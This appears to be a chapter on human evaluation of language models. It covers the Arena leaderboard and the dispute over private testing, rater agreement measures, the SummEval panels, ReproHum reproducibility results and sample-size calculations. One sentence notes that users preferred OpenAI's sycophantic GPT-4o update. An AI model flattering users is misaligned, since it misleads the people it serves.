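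On Arena, the person who writes the request also rates the answers, so no rater has to guess what the request was for. But many visitors may write requests to test models rather than because they need the answer. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly LLM hobbyists and researchers. The *FAQ* also lists students, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions.

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A program sorted the requests into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of requests. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

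Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes began to count on 12 May. Requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each bias, to estimate its effect and remove it from the ratings. It adjusts for the style of an answer in a similar way.

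Arena also adjusts for how often it shows each pair of models. It shows new and leading models more often than others, so it gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

The top models' scores are very close. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. By the formula above, the leader would beat the fifteenth model only about 55% of the time. The ratings are also uncertain, which makes many of the ranks even less meaningful. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet, listed Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099. The outlet advised readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places the model could have,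 given all the margins of error.

### The dispute over private testing

Model developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that this had distorted the rankings. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the results, so they could release the variant with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

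The highest of several measured ratings is likely to be too high, because each rating depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model, and each copy's rating has a margin of error of ±20 points. On average, the highest rating would be about 16 points too high with ten copies and about 20 points too high with 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model by the AI company Cohere, without telling the site's operators that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also reports a simulation, but its figures for the gain are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20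 variants in another.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, so the 100-point figure had nothing to do with the real site. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, as identical copies should. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

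LMArena is probably right about how much luck affects scores. A developer could gain 100 points from ten variants only if the variants differed far more than Arena's margins of error can explain. But even 11 points can matter among the top models. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 points separated fifth place from thirteenth.

Private testing also affects scores because the variants may really differ, and more votes will not remove this effect. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B is larger than chance would usually produce. A developer who picks the version that Arena's voters like best will keep most of that advantage. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models, but that assumes the voters' favourite is also the best model for everyone else. This assumption is not always safe, since users preferred OpenAI's sycophantic update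 to GPT-4o.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies get more data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models had received about 30% between them. Arena's weighting can correct the ratings for unequal exposure, but other developers still miss out on the requests they weren't sent. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure gains with human voters. The result is still some evidence that the data helps models do better on Arena, because ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's.

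Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. But Arena's rules as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, which was to publish every score.

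Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Neither interest shows that anyone's figures are wrong, but the figures would be easier to check if Arena published the private scores.

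### How format and instructions can change a ranking

The same opinions can produce different winners in different formats. Suppose the charity's raters would give A's letter a 5 and B's a 4 for seven requests out of ten. For the other three, A's letter cites a made-up law and gets a 1, while B's gets another 4. A wins 70% of the pairwise comparisons, but B has the higher average rating, 4.0 against 3.8. If the charity marks errors instead, the result depends on the weights. Suppose A's only errors are the three made-up laws, and B's are ten typos that count for 1 point each. B has the lower penalty, 10 against 15, if a major error counts for 5 points, but A does, 6 against 10, if it counts for 2.

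The format doesn't always matter this much. Khashabi and colleagues built GENIE, an early attempt to standardise human evaluation with public leaderboards and fixed instructions for each task. To design it, they had raters judge one model's answers to 360 questions on three different days, using both a two-point and a five-point scale. Neither the choice of scale nor the choice between averaging the labels and taking a majority vote had much effect on how stable the scores were. Spreading the same number of labels over more answers improved stability more. But the experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether the scale would change a ranking, and its questions had fairly definite answers.

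Khashabi and colleagues also wanted absolute scores, so that they could compare each new model with all the earlier ones without collecting new labels for the old models. Chen and colleagues later found that people become harder to please, which suggests that such comparisons can become unreliable over long periods unless raters rejudge some of the old answers.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. It lists sensitivity to rating scales and unstable rankings among the problems researchers have found in human evaluation, but does not estimate how often a change of format would reverse a result.

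To assess their own voters' judgements, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of Arena comparisons again, without seeing the models' names, and to check the facts with a search engine. This gives some idea of how different instructions might affect raters' judgements.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against | Arena users | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
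| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The users and both students put GPT-4 Turbo first, but the students gave it a bigger lead. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than Llama 2 against GPT-4 Turbo according to the users and the first student, but slightly worse according to the second student. That reversal could easily be chance, because the sample was only 160 comparisons. The larger lead may come from the fact-checking, since Chiang and colleagues found that users sometimes overlooked factual errors. But the students also had more expertise than a typical visitor might, and they had not written the requests, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

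## How closely do raters agree, and what does agreement show?

The two graduate students who rejudged a sample of Chatbot Arena votes had the same instructions, but GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo differed between their labels. A gap like this could come from chance, carelessness or a difference in what the two students value. To find out which, evaluators measure how consistently people label the same answers within one panel, between two panels, or between a study and a later repeat of it.

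### Agreement within a panel

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two housing advisers each approve or reject the same 100 draft letters. Both approve 40 letters and both reject 25. The first alone approves 20, and the second alone approves 15. They agree on 65 letters, or 65%.

Some of that agreement is luck. The first adviser approves 60% of the letters and the second approves 55%. If they had approved letters at those rates without reading them, both would have approved 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% and both would have rejected 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would have agreed on 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, Pₐ, exceeds the chance agreement, P_c, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

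κ = (Pₐ − P_c) / (1 − P_c) = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by counting agreement over every pair of them.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers deserve the same label. Suppose the next 100 letters are much better, and each adviser rejects only five, but they never reject the same letter. They agree on 90 letters. Chance agreement is now 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Randolph's kappa, a variant, assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to pick any label. With two labels, chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa for the same letters is 0.80. A published kappa therefore means little unless the researchers say which version they used and how often raters gave each label.

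Both versions count every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha lets researchers count a 5 against a 1 as worse than a 5 against a 4. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected if someone had dealt out the same marks at random, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

With numerical marks, researchers usually measure disagreement by the squared difference. If two advisers give one letter 5 and 4, a second 3 and 3, and a third 1 and 2, the average squared difference between their marks is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six marks is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. The advisers gave the same mark to only one of the three letters, but they ranked the letters in the same order.

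The intraclass correlation also suits numerical marks. It divides the variance of the marks, a measure of how widely they spread, into a part that comes from differences between the answers and a part that comes from the raters:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters)

If both parts equal 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.5. Suppose the charity then drops its weakest models. The remaining letters are all fairly good, so the variance between them falls to 0.25 and the intraclass correlation falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although the advisers are just as careful as before. Some versions of the intraclass correlation count it as disagreement when a rater always marks one point lower, and others ignore such constant differences.

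Low agreement can mean that the answers hardly differ. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) mentions this explanation, along with a poorly defined task. The best models have become more alike, so raters who compare only those models will probably agree less, even if they are no worse at rating than before.

Researchers often don't report how closely raters agree. A 2019 review by Amidei and colleagues, cited by Celikyilmaz and colleagues, found that only 18% of 135 papers on text generation analysed agreement. In those that did, agreement was usually below the level considered acceptable on most scales. Similarly, *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found agreement figures in only four of 14 studies in which experts had assessed answers to clinical questions.

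### The limit that noisy raters set

Averaging several raters' marks cancels out some of their individual quirks. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, which researchers can estimate by correlating two raters' marks for the same answers, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries, made by having 16 systems each summarize the same 100 articles. Three experts marked every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates the reliability of a single expert's coherence marks at 0.559. For the average of three experts' marks, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792. The average of ten such experts' marks would have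 a reliability of about 0.93.

The noise that remains limits how well anything else can correlate with the panel. If 79.2% of the variance in the experts' average reflects something they all respond to and the rest is noise, a perfect metric could predict the shared part but none of the noise. Its correlation with the panel would be the square root of the reliability:

highest possible correlation = √R_k = √0.792 ≈ 0.890

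A metric with a correlation of 0.80 on coherence would therefore be closer to perfect than it looks. The limits for the other three qualities range from 0.845 to 0.982. The GPT-4 scores in *G-EVAL* had an average correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of these summaries, so noise in the experts' marks explains only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently, but SummEval's experts did not. They scored the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's first-round scores. If an expert changed a score to match a colleague's mistaken one, the formula treats the shared mistake as accurate agreement. The true limit is therefore probably somewhat lower than 0.890.

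### SummEval's two panels

SummEval also had five crowd raters mark each summary, using the same instructions as the experts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts' first round, so the crowd agreed more closely. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, after they had seen each other's scores. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, while others may have moved towards the majority. Either change would raise alpha, so the increase doesn't show that the second round was more accurate.

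SummEval found almost no correlation between the two panels' average marks, and used the expert marks in the rest of its work. Narayanan returned to the data to examine what this meant for researchers who test an LLM judge by its agreement with people. The judge in the table below is the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and all the figures are correlations.

| Quality | Experts' average and crowd's average | One crowd rater and the other four | LLM judge and experts | LLM judge and crowd |
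|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.627 | 0.568 | 0.030 |
| Consistency | 0.006 | 0.628 | 0.605 | 0.025 |
| Fluency | 0.052 | 0.618 | 0.433 | 0.028 |
| Relevance | 0.072 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.073 |

The judge would seem fairly good to a researcher who had only the expert marks, but useless to one who had only the crowd marks. A better judge would still have disagreed with the crowd. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but with the crowd it never exceeded 0.053. The experts' marks did not predict the crowd's marks either.

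Random noise can't explain the gap, because the average of five crowd raters had a reliability of about 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.79 for the three experts' coherence marks. Researchers sometimes correct a correlation for noise by dividing it by the highest value that the raters' reliability allows. This raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.568 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033.

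Narayanan then analysed what the crowd raters had been responding to. If some of the 16 systems write better summaries than others, and raters notice, then knowing which system wrote a summary will explain part of the variance in the marks. It explained between 18% and 34% of the variance in the experts' marks, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than if the marks had been shuffled at random. Knowing which article was summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's marks, compared with about 6% for shuffled marks. The crowd raters tended to give all 16 summaries of one article higher marks than all 16 of another, but they did not consistently prefer any system.

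This is the difference between reliability and validity. The crowd's marks were reliable, because another crowd rater would probably have given similar ones, but they were not a valid measure of which system writes better summaries, because they did not separate the systems. They could be valid for another purpose, such as finding out which news stories people enjoy reading about, but nobody has tested that.

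The analysis also does not show that the experts' marks were valid. A panel has to separate the systems to be useful for ranking them, but raters could do that for a bad reason. The systems differed a good deal in summary length, and differences between systems explained about 34% of the variance in length (on a logarithmic scale). A panel that marked summaries purely by length would therefore pass this test as easily as the experts did. Controlling for length barely changed the experts' result, which is some evidence that they did not mark this way.

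It is still unclear why the crowd raters marked as they did. SummEval reports a halo effect, in which crowd raters gave a summary similar marks for all four qualities. But if they had simply been marking overall quality, their overall marks should have matched the experts', and the correlation was only 0.068. Their marks also had almost no relation to length. Which article was summarised explains only a small part of their agreement with each other, and which system wrote the summary explains none of it. Most of the agreement was specific to individual summaries.

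A data error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's marks to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the raters would still agree with each other, and their marks would still depend on the article but not on the system. There is no direct evidence that this happened. However, Narayanan checked the data partly by reproducing published alpha values, which couldn't detect such an error because alpha only compares marks given to the same item.

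The two panels also differed in procedure, since only the experts had a second round. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowd raters do poor work. The crowd raters in this study had passed a screening, were native English speakers and earned an average of $12 an hour. The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that professional translators marking errors ranked systems substantially differently from crowd raters giving overall scores.

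The comparison would be hard to repeat on other datasets. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test LLM judges or similar tools, and only SummEval allowed this analysis of individual answers. Some of the others, for instance, had no second panel that rated the same answers, or published the labels without showing which panel gave them.

### Repeating whole studies

Raters in one study may agree closely because they share a set of instructions, an interface or a background. Finding out whether a result depends on these requires repeating the study with new raters. ReproHum, a British-funded project involving about 20 laboratories, set out to do this systematically for human evaluations of language systems. Some of its results appeared through ReproNLP, a series of joint exercises in which teams repeated published experiments.

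The project had trouble finding experiments it could repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, began with 177 papers published in two leading venues between 2018 and 2022. They removed papers without a suitable human evaluation, and a few whose evaluations would have required over $2,000 in payments to raters or specialists such as doctors. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of the remaining 116 papers, and the type of rater was not specified in 37.

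Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers published enough information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. Belz and colleagues wrote to the authors and, even after reminders, got replies for only 39% of the papers. Many authors who replied had changed jobs and no longer had the files. Belz and colleagues got enough information to examine 20 papers in detail. For 15 of these, or 13% of the original 116, they had complete information for at least one experiment.

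*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) checked the estimate on a random sample of 20 papers from a larger set. Again, only 5% (one paper) had made public both the texts raters saw and the form they filled in. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it makes it unlikely that most evaluations are repeatable.

Some of the experiments had flaws too serious to copy. Belz and colleagues selected six for repetition and at first found only one without problems. In the others, researchers had failed to shuffle the answers as they intended, published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, or barred people who failed an attention check but kept the labels those people had already given. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* later reported flaws in at least one experiment from every paper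 the project had selected. Some bugs loaded the wrong outputs for raters to judge. The project stopped trying to copy the originals exactly and instead corrected and standardised the experiments, then had two laboratories run each one.

Early attempts to repeat human evaluations had poor results. Belz and colleagues reviewed repeats from earlier exercises and found none that ranked the systems in the same order on every quality the raters had judged. The repeat scores usually correlated positively with the original ones, but in most cases not strongly.

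*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), the newest round, had more mixed results. It reported eight repeats of six experiments, each covering one quality. The last column below shows how much a system's score varied between the original and its repeats, as a percentage of the average score, corrected for the small number of studies. Belz and colleagues call a value up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

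| What raters judged | Raters in original / repeats | Pairs of systems in the original order | Average variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 / 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 2 / 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 / 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept their meaning | 6 / 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
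| Overall quality of document summaries | 4 / 4 and 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Whether paraphrases kept their meaning | unknown / 120 and 120 | 6 of 6, both times | 4.1 |

The full ranking of the systems stayed the same in three of the six experiments. A ranking can stay the same even when the marks change. The new raters of the story questions gave every system a lower mark than the original raters had, and the best automatic system fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the order did not change. A developer looking for the best system would have chosen the same one from either study, but a developer who required an average of at least 4 would have accepted the best automatic system only in the original study.

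The experiment on scientific definitions had the most worrying result. Two raters, who could look things up online, checked definitions by three systems. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. In the repeat, the new pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared. In the experiment on restyled sentences, the system that scored highest in the original study came last in the repeat.

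Belz and colleagues also pooled the rounds from 2023 to 2025. Of the 26 sets of judgements, eight had good reproducibility by their standard, 13 medium and five poor. Some sets include two repeats and others only one, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Larger panels, simpler tasks and fewer response options tended to go with closer results. The average variation was about 16 when raters compared systems and 23 when they rated each answer separately. The collection is small and varied, and many of the experiments with large panels also asked simple questions, so it is hard to say which feature made the difference.

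ReproHum's sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because it includes only experiments whose authors had kept their files and answered emails, and because the project corrected flaws where it found them. On the other hand, the project left out the most expensive evaluations and those that used medical specialists, and some of these may be more careful than average.

Belz and colleagues also used LLMs for the first time to help decide between contradictory studies. On the definitions, the LLMs' ratings agreed with the original study's. On the document summaries, they agreed with the original and one repeat against the other repeat. On the restyled sentences, the LLMs' order of the systems was slightly closer to the original study's but their scores were closer to the repeat's, so they did not settle the matter. These results are weak evidence about which raters were right,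 because researchers mainly judge LLMs as evaluators by how well they agree with people. The organisers expect the 2025 round to be the last, so there may be no later one to test whether newer evaluations do better.

#### Agreement is a poor guide to whether a result will repeat

Belz and colleagues write that agreement between raters "falls far short" of showing that repeating an experiment would give similar results. Two of the project's experiments show this in opposite ways.

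*With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated an evaluation of a program that highlights translation errors, using two new raters and the same texts, instructions and interface. The new raters agreed with each other slightly more than the original pair did on whether each highlighted passage was correctly translated (kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.53). The broad conclusions held, but the program's precision in finding omissions, meaning the share of its warnings that were right, fell from 36.3% to 14.2%.

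The raters' detailed answers suggest why. The original pair classified 107 passages as real omissions of trivial or inferable information, while the new pair classified only seven that way. The new pair more often called the translation correct and said that the missing information didn't matter. The two pairs seem to have drawn the line between an error and a harmless omission in different places. Kappa doesn't measure this difference because it only compares raters within a pair.

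*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an earlier study and found the same overall ranking, although agreement between raters was low in both studies. Three new raters ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.26 in the original study and 0.35 in the repeat. In both, people's explanations ranked first, followed by those from the more elaborate of two models and then those from the simpler one. The two panels' average ranks for individual explanations had a correlation of about 0.54.

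Alpha can be low while the order of systems stays stable, because each system's score averages many labels. Each new rater ranked explanations for 40 claims, so disagreements about single explanations could largely cancel out. Differences in how strictly raters judge don't cancel out, however many passages they judge, because they shift every label in the same direction. Agreement figures mainly capture disagreement over individual answers, so a ranking can be sound despite low agreement, and a score can be misleading even when agreement is high.

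Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) give two broad reasons why identical experiments can have different results: the samples of answers or raters may differ, or somebody may have run one of the experiments badly. One failed repeat usually can't show which happened. A second repeat helps, which is why ReproHum planned two for each experiment.

### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement between raters as a problem. Narayanan cites a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank and earlier work by Nie and colleagues as arguing that disagreement is signal rather than noise. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that Amidei and colleagues made a similar point about generated text in 2018, arguing that language is so rich and varied that pushing for the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*,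 question whether a text has an objective quality, and note that evaluators of humour and metaphor need to take account of raters' culture and background.

The tenant's letter supports this view. Suppose half of the charity's raters always prefer the stern letter and the other half always prefer the friendly one. Each letter wins 50% of the comparisons and kappa is close to zero, the same figures the charity would get if the raters tossed coins. If the preferences are real, the charity should probably offer clients both kinds of letter, but if the raters are tossing coins, it has learned nothing. Telling all the raters to prefer a friendly tone could raise kappa, but then the charity wouldn't find out that half of them prefer the stern letter.

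This argument is strong for matters of taste, but much of the disagreement in the studies above has another source. Whether a definition contains a factual error is not a matter of taste, yet the experiment in which raters judged this had the worst repeat of the 2025 round. Either at least one pair of raters missed errors or marked correct definitions as wrong, or the instructions were too unclear about what counted as an error.

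How researchers ask a question also affects agreement. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians assess 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians for each answer. Some answers came from doctors and others from GPT-4 or Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The physicians rated half of their assigned answers as a whole and half one sentence at a time. Randolph's kappa for medical correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. For relevance, kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.32, perhaps because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The physicians' medical opinions presumably did not change between the two tasks, so the format must have caused a good part of the disagreement.

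Real differences in preference can also make a small study unstable. If 70% of all tenants prefer the friendly letter and the charity asks five of them at random, there is about a 16% chance that most of the five will prefer the stern one. Two charities that each ask their own five tenants will reach opposite conclusions about 27% of the time, even if every tenant answers carefully and sincerely. People who regard disagreement as information therefore have as much reason as anyone to want larger panels, because they need to know how many people hold each view, which is harder to estimate than which view is more common.

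Agreement statistics can't separate preference from noise, but asking the same raters again can help. A rater who prefers the same answer a month later probably has a real preference, while one who switches may have been guessing. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians repeat some assessments for this reason, but only for six answers in each format, which is too few to support a conclusion. Repeated labels can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes consistently.

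Researchers also need to keep each person's labels and some record of who gave them. According to Dhar and colleagues, Amidei and colleagues suggested reporting correlation as well as agreement. This would help identify raters who use different parts of the scale but rank the answers in the same order. It would not reveal two groups with opposite tastes once their labels had been averaged. Some datasets are released with disagreement already removed. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated chatbot answers that Narayanan examined, include only the three raters who agreed most, out of up to five for each answer. Agreement calculated from those labels will look higher than it was among all the raters, and raters with unusual but sincere preferences are the most likely to be missing.

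## How many judgements does a comparison need, and what do they cost?

Yang and colleagues attributed the lack of a comparison between fine-tuned models and LLMs partly to the cost of human evaluation. That cost is the number of judgements multiplied by the price of each. The number depends mostly on how close the models are in quality and how consistently people judge them, and the price depends on how long it takes to read an answer properly.

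### The sample for a close contest

Suppose the housing charity runs n pairwise comparisons without ties to see which of two models writes better letters. If the models were equally good, model A's win rate would vary by chance around 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.25/n). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided no more than 5% of the time. To meet that threshold, A's win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

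If A's true win rate were exactly at that threshold, about half of all studies would fall short of it by chance, so the charity needs a margin. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true win rate p has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.80 in total:

p − 0.5 = 2.80 × √(0.25/n)

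n = 7.84 × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 196 decisive comparisons, 55% takes 784, and 52% takes 4,900. Halving the lead over 50% quadruples the number needed. The charity's earlier result of 96 wins to 64 is statistically significant, but it was a little lucky, because with 160 decisive comparisons and a true win rate of 60%, more than a quarter of studies would not find a significant difference. If raters call a tie one time in five, the charity has to collect 980 comparisons to get the 784 decisive ones needed to detect a 55% win rate.

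The gaps between leading models are small, so confirming them takes many votes. In November 2026, the top model on Arena was expected to beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time, and confirming that lead directly would take about 780 decisive votes between the two. LMArena thought a developer might gain 11 rating points from private testing. That gain corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%, which would take about 7,800 decisive votes to confirm.

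A study that is too small can also mislead when its result is significant. If A's true win rate is 52% and the charity runs only 100 comparisons, A has to win at least 60 of them for the result to be significant. Any significant result in A's favour will therefore overstate its lead at least fivefold. B also has about a 1% chance of a significant win, against about 7% for A, so roughly one significant result in seven would favour B, the weaker model.

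### What rater error adds

So far, every rater has picked the better letter. Suppose instead that a rater reverses the true preference with probability e. A then gets a recorded win either when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

recorded win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

The measured lead equals the true lead multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.25, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52.5%, and the charity needs about 3,100 comparisons instead of 780.

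Agreement between raters roughly indicates the size of this penalty. If two raters err independently and there are no ties, they agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², and the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1/(2A − 1). This factor is 1.25 at 90% agreement, 1.7 at 80%, and 4 at 62.5%, which corresponds to e = 0.25.

The calculation assumes that every disagreement is a mistake. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, 52.5% may be the true share of judgements that favour A, with no larger lead obscured by errors. The charity still needs the bigger sample to detect this lead. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely to hurt either model. If raters favour one model for a bad reason, collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

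Having three people judge each pair and taking the majority reduces the effect of rater errors. If each rater is wrong 25% of the time (e = 0.25), the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. The charity then needs about 1,660 pairs of letters and nearly 5,000 labels, compared with 3,100 of each if one rater judges each pair. When requests are plentiful, it is cheaper to label new ones than to label the old ones again. Khashabi and colleagues likewise got more stable scores by spreading their labels over more answers. Repeated labelling can be cheaper when each request is expensive to create, as with professional tasks.

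Better instructions can be cheaper than either. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) describes a repeat of an earlier evaluation of restaurant descriptions. Raters in the repeat got clearer definitions and guidance, and they agreed more closely. If clearer instructions cut the charity's error rate from 25% to 15%, it would need about half as many labels.

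### Why more requests can't replace more raters

The errors above are independent from one judgement to the next, so they average out. Raters also have lasting preferences, which don't average out over requests. For example, one caseworker may like A's brisk style in every letter she reads.

To see the effect, suppose each rater marks both models' letters from 0 to 100, and the charity calculates A's average lead. A strict rater marks both letters down, and a difficult request makes both letters worse, so most of the effect of strictness and difficulty cancels. Four sources of variation remain in A's lead:

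variance ≈ V_request/N + V_generation/(N × G) + V_rater/R + V_slips/L

- V_request is how much A's lead differs from one request to another, and N is the number of requests.
- V_generation is how much the lead would change if the models answered the same request again, and G is the number of answers that each model gives to each request.
- V_rater is how much A's lead differs from one rater to another, and R is the number of raters.
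- V_slips covers whatever is left, such as a moment's inattention, and L is the total number of labels.

Adding requests shrinks every term except V_rater/R. Suppose each request goes to one rater, and the variance from requests, generations and slips totals 400 per request. Suppose also that V_rater is 25, which means raters' personal leanings typically differ by about 5 points.

| Raters | Requests | Standard error of A's lead (points) |
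|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Forty raters who mark 100 pairs of letters in total give a more precise answer than four raters who mark 10,000. With four raters, the standard error can't fall below 2.5 points however many letters they read, so the charity can't reliably detect a lead smaller than about 7 points.

The limit applies when the four people stand in for a larger group, such as all tenants or all housing lawyers. It doesn't apply if the charity only wants to measure those four people's preferences, for example because they are the caseworkers who will edit every letter. Belz and colleagues found that when studies had larger panels, repeats tended to come closer to the original results. This calculation would predict that, but those studies also tended to ask simpler questions.

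### Evidence that studies were too small

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined the size of 117 human evaluations from 41 papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2019. In each, people rated a new model and the best older one on a scale. About 69% of these comparisons used 100 answers or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per answer, but a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each answer got.

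Estimating the power of such studies requires knowing how much raters and answers vary, but papers rarely reported this. Card and colleagues therefore measured the variation in several large published datasets and used the results to simulate thousands of experiments. The simulations included raters' lasting preferences for one system, but not the variation between repeated generations.

With three raters, 100 answers and the variation found in most of the datasets, a study could reliably detect only differences of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, which readers would probably notice without a study. Detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings per answer, even with less variation. These thresholds come from a few datasets that happened to be available, so they would differ for other tasks.

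Howcroft and Rieser argued that the situation was worse, because most researchers also analysed their ratings inefficiently. Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, whereas an ordinal model requires only that the categories be in order. The model supposes that each rater has a continuous impression of quality, and it estimates the thresholds between categories.

In Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, the ordinal model had about as much statistical power with 50 answers as the usual method had with 100, so using it could halve the cost of a study. But they generated the simulated ratings from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage it might not have with real raters. They also ran only 100 simulations for each design, so each estimate of power could be off by up to about ten percentage points.

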